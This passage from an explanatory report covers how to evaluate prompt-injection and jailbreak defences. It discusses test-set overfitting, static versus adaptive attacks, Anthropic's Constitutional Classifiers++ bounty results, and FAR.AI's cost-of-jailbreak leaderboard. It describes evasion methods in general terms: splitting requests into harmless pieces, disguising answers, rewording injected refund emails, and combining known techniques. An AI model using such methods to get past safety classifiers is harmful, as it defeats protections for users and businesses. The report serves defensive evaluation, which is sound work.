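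From April to June 2026, the loop handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that generate its examples are weak in such languages. Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. Its novelty check never triggered on the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, which read like ordinary statements, so AdaptiveGuard never learned them. A loop that finds new attacks only by their unusual form will miss such threats.

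Human labels may matter less when attacks change slowly. Piet and colleagues retrained a detector every week on its own verdicts about that week's prompts. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as a detector retrained on true labels, while one never retrained caught 95.8%. But when the initial training used only a week of labelled data instead of a month, the detector retrained on its own verdicts did slightly worse than the one never retrained (97.5% against 98.0%, at a 1% false positive rate). The researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to fool the detector, and they expect the method to fail when a completely new technique appears suddenly.

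### How repeated use wears out a test set

A team can overfit to a held-out set without ever training on it. Suppose the shop builds 20 candidate detectors that each truly catch 90% of attacks, scores them all on the same 400 held-out attacks and picks the best. Each score has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the luckiest of 20 candidates will score, on average, 1.87 standard errors above its true rate. So the winner will appear to catch about 92.8% of attacks, 2.8 points more than it really does. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this gap the winner's curse. It also affects public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how developers could privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chat models by users' votes, and publish only the best.

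The errors are usually not independent, because similar detectors tend to miss the same attacks. An unusually easy set of fixtures raises all 20 scores together, and this shared luck averages out over many possible sets. The inflation that remains on average comes from differences between the candidates. If any two of them disagree on a share d of the n attacks, it is approximately

1.87 × √(d / 2n).

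If two detectors each catch 90% of attacks and their errors are independent, they would disagree on 18% of attacks, and the inflation would again be 2.8 points. If they disagree on only 4.5%, the inflation is 1.4 points.

Real models make similar mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. If the shop's candidates were as similar, the winner's score would be about 1.8 points too high.

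These calculations assume that the shop built all 20 candidates before it saw any scores. In a retraining loop, each version depends on earlier results. Mania and colleagues explain that, with n test examples, the possible error grows with √(log(k)/n) for k candidates fixed in advance, but in the worst case can grow with √(k/n) when each candidate depends on earlier scores. Going from 20 candidates to 80 raises the first quantity by about 21% and doubles the second. Other researchers found little or no overfitting from reuse when they built new test sets for ImageNet and a second image benchmark that had been used for years. But ImageNet's 50,000 test images also tighten its bound, and the shop has a few thousand attacks at most.

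Scores for each family give developers more information to overfit to than one overall score does. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), the number of test cases needed for reliable reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Its experiments deliberately exploited this weakness on four language-model benchmarks, so it is unclear how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. The shop's release rule sets a minimum score for every family, so the shop should be careful about who sees those scores.

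A pass-or-fail result can also mislead if the team keeps submitting detectors until one passes. With 50 attacks in a family, a detector with a true detection rate of 85% has a 22% chance of meeting a 90% minimum. If the team submits five such detectors with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 71%.

### Making a test set last

The most direct remedy is to write new attacks. If the shop scores its winning detector on 400 new attacks of the same kind, the expected score is the true 90%. The new attacks may be harder than the old ones, so the shop should run the previous version on them too. If both versions score lower than before, the new attacks are probably harder. If only the new version does, it has probably overfitted to the old set.

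Another remedy is to limit what developers learn from each test. Suppose they submit ten versions and see the exact number of attacks caught out of 400 each time. There are 401⁹ possible sequences of results before the tenth version, and each could lead to a different design. If they see only pass or fail, there are only 2⁹, or 512, sequences. With fewer possible designs, there is less chance that one of them fits the test set by luck.

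Several methods work by limiting feedback. *The Ladder* (2015) updates a competitor's published score only when a submission clearly beats their previous best. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm that can check many hypotheses against the same held-out data, even when each depends on earlier answers, with a mathematical guarantee against overfitting. For systems that improve themselves, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes returning only accept or reject. It sets a total allowance for wrong decisions and divides it among all possible sequences of answers.

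A team with too few attacks for several separate sets can split the same data many different ways. For each split, it chooses the best candidate on one part and scores that candidate on the other. The average score estimates how well the team's whole selection process works. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* uses this approach.

The shop could combine these remedies by using three sets of attacks. Developers would use a development set as often as they liked and see every result. Someone outside the development team would run the held-out set for release decisions, perhaps four times a quarter, and report only whether the version passed. The shop would keep a final set sealed until it had chosen a version and wanted to publish a detection rate or compare that version with a competitor's product. It would then run the version on the final set once and report the result, even if it was disappointing.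 If developers used that result to improve the detector, the shop would move the attacks to the regression set, and the red team would have to write a new final set.

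## Testing with attackers who respond, and with real traffic

Even a final set that nobody has opened contains only attacks written before the test. Replaying it estimates how often the detector catches attacks like those. But someone who wants a fraudulent refund can email the shop, see whether the email works, and write a different one if it doesn't. To learn how long the detector can keep stopping such a person, the shop needs testers who change their attacks in response to the results. The shop also needs to test on real messages, because fixtures give only a rough idea of how many customers the detector will inconvenience.

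### Average attacks and worst cases

Let S(a) be 1 if attack a succeeds against the finished application and 0 if it fails. For stored attacks a₁ to aₙ, the static attack success rate is the average

(S(a₁) + S(a₂) + … + S(aₙ)) / n.

The worst case is the maximum of S(a) over every attack that someone could write. It is 1 if any of them works, so the shop's detector could stop all 400 stored emails and still have a worst case of 1. Almost any real system probably has a worst case of 1, so the worst case is a poor score. It is more useful to estimate how much effort an attacker needs to find an attack that works.

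If each new email has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 independent attempts. An attacker who learns from the failures should need fewer attempts.

How much an attacker can learn depends on the channel. An attacker using the chat window sees every reply, including any notice that the layer blocked the message, and can try again within seconds. An attacker who emails the support inbox may find out only whether a refund arrived. A team planning an adaptive test has to decide how much of this feedback to give its attackers and should report that decision with the results.

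In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues defeated most of 12 published defences that had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Static and adaptive attacks on the same defences

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences against indirect injection, including Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Meta SecAlign. The tests used AgentDojo's four simulated environments. The static attacks were the benchmark's own templates. The adaptive attacks came from six automated methods that revised the injection based on what the agent did. For each defence, the researchers took the success rates of the strongest static attack and the strongest adaptive attack, then averaged each rate across the defences.

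When the agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

However, the static rates cover 420 cases and the adaptive rates only 40, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much. He et al. call the 40 cases a "vulnerable subset" and selected them separately for each model. If these cases are easier to attack than the rest, part of the gap between the static and adaptive rates comes from the choice of cases. Comparing static and adaptive attacks on the same 40 cases would remove this problem.

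Selection probably can't explain the whole gap. PIGuard, Meta SecAlign and a third defence, MELON, had low static rates but adaptive rates of up to 50%. A static rate of 4% on 420 cases is about 17 successes. Even if all 17 were in the 40-case subset, the static rate there would be only about 42%. So if a defence had a static rate of 4% or lower and an adaptive rate of 50%, the adaptive attacks must have succeeded in some cases where the static ones failed. The size of the gap is uncertain, since a rate of 50% on 40 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%.

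He and colleagues argue that these defences share a weakness because they all react to whether a text resembles an injection, and the attacker controls the text. An attacker can reword an email until it no longer looks suspicious while still asking for the same refund. The researchers trained their own defence, which checks whether each tool call follows from the user's task. The same six methods succeeded against it in 2.92% of cases on average with one model and 3.75% with the other. With 40 cases per method, that would be seven and nine successes in 240. These results are much better, but they cover only the six methods the researchers tried.

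Tests on whole models also suggest that single fixed messages don't fully measure how well a model resists attack. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 closed models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, neither of which is current, had single-message attack success rates of 2.19% and 2.74%, but multi-turn rates of 11.16% and 24.68%. A company choosing between them would have seen almost no difference in a single-message test. Three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single messages. These results don't directly compare static attacks with adaptive ones, because a multi-turn attack can follow a fixed script.

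### Why fixed attacks are still worth replaying

Many attackers don't search for weaknesses in a detector. The users in the Talos logs mostly claimed to have permission, and one switched to another model after meeting resistance. A detector that stops simple attempts gets rid of some attackers and makes the others work harder.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the nonprofit FAR.AI. They recommend input and output filters for catching direct violations and known attack patterns, but only as one part of a defence, because attackers can often get past them by disguising or rephrasing a request. They also expect public attacks to work less well when copied word for word than when adapted, since developers patch the versions that circulate widely.

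Fixed attacks are also better for comparing two versions of a system. Timm and colleagues ran the same expert-built attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. They counted universal jailbreaks, which they define as single attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject area. The number fell from ten to zero in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four areas. If attackers had written new attacks for each version, it would have been hard to tell whether the model had changed or the attackers had done better work.

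The shop can replay its 400 attacks after every change to the detector, but it can probably afford a serious red-team campaign only a few times a year. Timm and colleagues recommend turning the jailbreaks that red teams find into templates for later tests.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic tested one response layer with stored attacks, live attackers and real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes four versions of the layer, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

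The project began with a failure that live testers found in its earliest version, which checked the prompt and the reply separately. Attackers got past it with two kinds of attack, one that splits a request into harmless-looking pieces and one that gets the model to disguise its answer. These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This did not reassure the researchers much, because the large difference between the two attacks suggested that someone could find one that damaged the answers less.

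They therefore built a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to get past but needed 50% more computing power than the earliest version. A two-stage cascade then reduced the computing power needed, and the final version reduced it further by using a probe as the first stage. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

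For the stored test, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The best probe on its own let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, almost as good as a classifier that used much more compute. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than either alone. It also worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than the two classifiers did.

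Stored exchanges could not show whether attackers would find a way around the new design, so Anthropic also paid people to look for one. Participants in its bounty programme had access to the protected model and looked for one method that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions they were given. The largest reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded the answers by comparing them with an unprotected model's. An attack counted as a high-risk finding if it answered at least six questions with at least half the detail of the unprotected model. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version.

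The last test was a shadow deployment, in which a detector runs in detect-only mode on real traffic. The final version ran this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall.

The table compares the four versions. Its exact 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published counts, assuming that findings occur independently.

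| Version | Relative computing cost | High-risk findings | Findings per million attempts (95% interval) | Production traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 (10–32) | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1–32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (3–21) | 0.036% |
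| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 0.050% |

The fall in computing cost is large and easy to verify. The improvement in security is less certain.

### How strong the security evidence is

The final version has the lowest rate of findings, but its interval includes the rates of all three other versions. If it were no better than the earliest version, and the 14 findings from these two versions' campaigns were distributed at random among all their attempts, the final version's campaign would have produced one finding or none about 15% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with a real improvement but don't rule out chance.

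The true uncertainty is larger because the attempts were not independent. The 198,000 attempts took place over 1,736 hours, almost two a minute, so many were probably small variations on one idea.

The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and stopped charging their queries against a limited credit. It also raised the rewards for attacks that answered every question and lowered them for less complete ones. The grading criteria probably helped the attackers. Free queries could have lowered the published rate, since people may have sent more messages per finding. The protected model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Opus 4 mattered little because the classifiers determine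 most of the system's security.

The time needed to find an attack is another measure of security, but it is hard to interpret here. The only high-risk finding against the final version took 30 hours, which the paper describes as the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. However, the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even if all the systems are equally hard to break.

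The results for the two-stage version depended heavily on who was attacking. In 569,000 attempts, no one in the bounty programme found a method that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. FAR.AI also found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Opus 4 and GPT-5 in 2025, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), though not necessarily through the same attacks. A bounty programme measures only how well a system resists the people who join, with the tools and time they have. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable success by outside experts against the final version, but the bounty results don't rule one out.

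On the stored test, the combinations look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose each detector's weight by minimising the attack success rate on the test set itself. The effect is probably small, since each combination has only one weight to adjust and equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier. The researchers also used the same exchanges to compare training methods, numbers of layers and the width of the window over which the probe averages its scores. If they chose their settings from those comparisons, the probe's own result is somewhat inflated too.

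The test also counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged the reply at any point, even if the attacker had already received most of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. A team can avoid the problem by grading only the text that reached the user before the flag.

During development, bugs in the surrounding software also worked as jailbreaks. A replay that sends text straight to the detector will miss such bugs, because the text never passes through the faulty software. At least some tests should therefore follow the same path as a customer's message.

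### What real traffic can measure

Real traffic shows how often a detector would interrupt people. Anthropic set the threshold for each of the first two versions to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In their first week on production traffic, the two versions refused 0.073% and 0.038%, a difference of almost a factor of two. The shop should expect its refusal rate to differ at least as much between its fixtures and its inbox.

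Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for an earlier published system. This headline comparison is less informative than it looks, because their own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The final version's main advantage over the two-stage cascade is therefore its cost, which is about an eighth as high, and possibly its security.

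Some flagged messages may be real attacks, so the flag rate is an upper limit on the share of traffic that is false alarms, not a false positive rate. If the system flags 0.05% of traffic, false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic. Someone has to read the flagged messages to find out how many are false alarms. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 messages a day would have about five to read.

Missed attacks are much harder to count. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks. Only about one unflagged message in 10,000 is a missed attack, so an employee would have to read about 10,000 unflagged messages to expect to find one. Reading the unflagged messages with the highest scores is more efficient, but it won't find attacks that the detector gave very low scores. The shop could also look for refunds that no customer requested, a check that doesn't depend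 on the detector's scores.

An overall rate can also hide a problem for one group of users. At the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers. Chemists and biologists make up a small share of most traffic, so a high false positive rate among them might hardly change the overall rate. The shop could break down its flags by type of message, and might find that most false alarms come from suppliers or from customers who write in a second language.

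Finally, nobody in a shadow deployment reacts to the detector. A customer whose message would have been blocked gets a normal answer and doesn't have to rephrase it, and an attacker learns nothing about what the detector catches. The shop will see those reactions only when it starts blocking. It could turn blocking on for a small share of conversations first, while keeping the dollar limit on refunds.

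### What an attack costs the attacker

Evaluators usually measure an attacker's effort in time or money. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. The testers still broke every system they tried, so the success rate stayed at 100% and would not have shown the improvement.

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates the cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. The tests used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

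Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each combination started with eight requests per area. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tested on 24 different requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, it was tested on all 72 in that area. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak. The first stage should eliminate few of these, because a combination that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests.

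| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The red-teamer's advantage is larger than the raw counts show, since the expert set was half the size of the random one. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the weakest models and areas were nearly the same in both sets. Random combinations of known techniques may therefore be a low-effort way to find where a system is weak, though they greatly understate its weakness against an experienced attacker.

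The counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues used language models to grade the replies and checked 600 of the verdicts by hand. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would be recorded as working on about 69% and would not count as universal. Missed successes are unlikely to explain the zeros for the two strongest models, because reviewers who checked 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models by hand found no successful jailbreaks.

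### How to read the dollar figures

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what the random search cost divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This is a simple average, but it treats ten near-copies of one jailbreak as ten separate discoveries. It also includes the cost of searching long after a real attacker would have stopped. Timm and colleagues therefore give a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works reliably:

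cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a combination passes a quick test on eight requests. If a combination passes, the attacker needs 103 attempts in total to confirm that it is reliable. N is the number of combinations in the set and W is the expected number that would pass both tests, so N / W is how many the attacker tries, on average, before finding one. R is at least 1 and is larger when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another.

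For example, if an attempt costs $0.04 and 10% of combinations pass the quick test, testing a combination costs $0.70 on average. If one in 50 works reliably and R is 2, the attacker can expect to spend $70. Confirming every combination without the quick test would cost $412.

The two estimates can disagree. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest area, cyber, at $24. The second estimate for cyber is $206, which is higher than for chemical ($102), radiological and nuclear ($136) or explosive threats ($164). Both methods rank the four models in the same order, and so did every variation of the second method's settings that Timm and colleagues tried. The ranking of models is therefore much more reliable than any single dollar figure or the ranking of areas within a model.

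The announcement also says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. But the technical report counts an attack towards that figure if it is universal in at least one area, and random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

The figure of over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the rule of three. None of 1,000 random combinations worked, which implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 do, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. The figure is therefore a lower limit on the average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least that an attacker will have to spend. If exactly one combination in 333 worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries.

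More importantly, the estimate covers only attackers who search through static attacks. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods, which revise an attack in response to the target, because they would have been too expensive to run on so many combinations and requests. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the strongest systems, where static attacks stop making progress. Breaking those two models could cost less than $14,000 with a good adaptive method, or much more without FAR.AI's software.

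Recent history supports this caution. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The restrictions ended on 30 June, after the jailbreak was addressed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI's test two weeks later is good evidence about the repaired version, but someone had found a serious weakness in the model only weeks before.

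FAR.AI plans to add new models as developers release them, but in November its announcement still described only the four models from July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent results. It measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's dollar figures, because a successful attempt may work for only one request. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contests relaunched in October with $300,000 in prizes.

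Cost alone doesn't show how serious an attack is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, Ferreira (2026) compares the proposal to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. The shop could grade its own findings similarly, so that an attack that exposes one order number counts less than one that triggers refunds.

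The cost of an attack is most useful to the shop when compared with what the attack can earn. Suppose the shop's red team needs 20 hours to find an email that triggers an unauthorised refund, and an attacker's time is worth $50 an hour. The attack then costs $1,000 to find. If refunds are limited to $50, the attacker breaks even after 20 refunds, but loses money if staff notice the pattern and block it after five. The shop can therefore make an attack unprofitable by improving the detector, lowering the refund limit or spotting repeated attacks sooner. A test that measures only the detector would miss the last two options.
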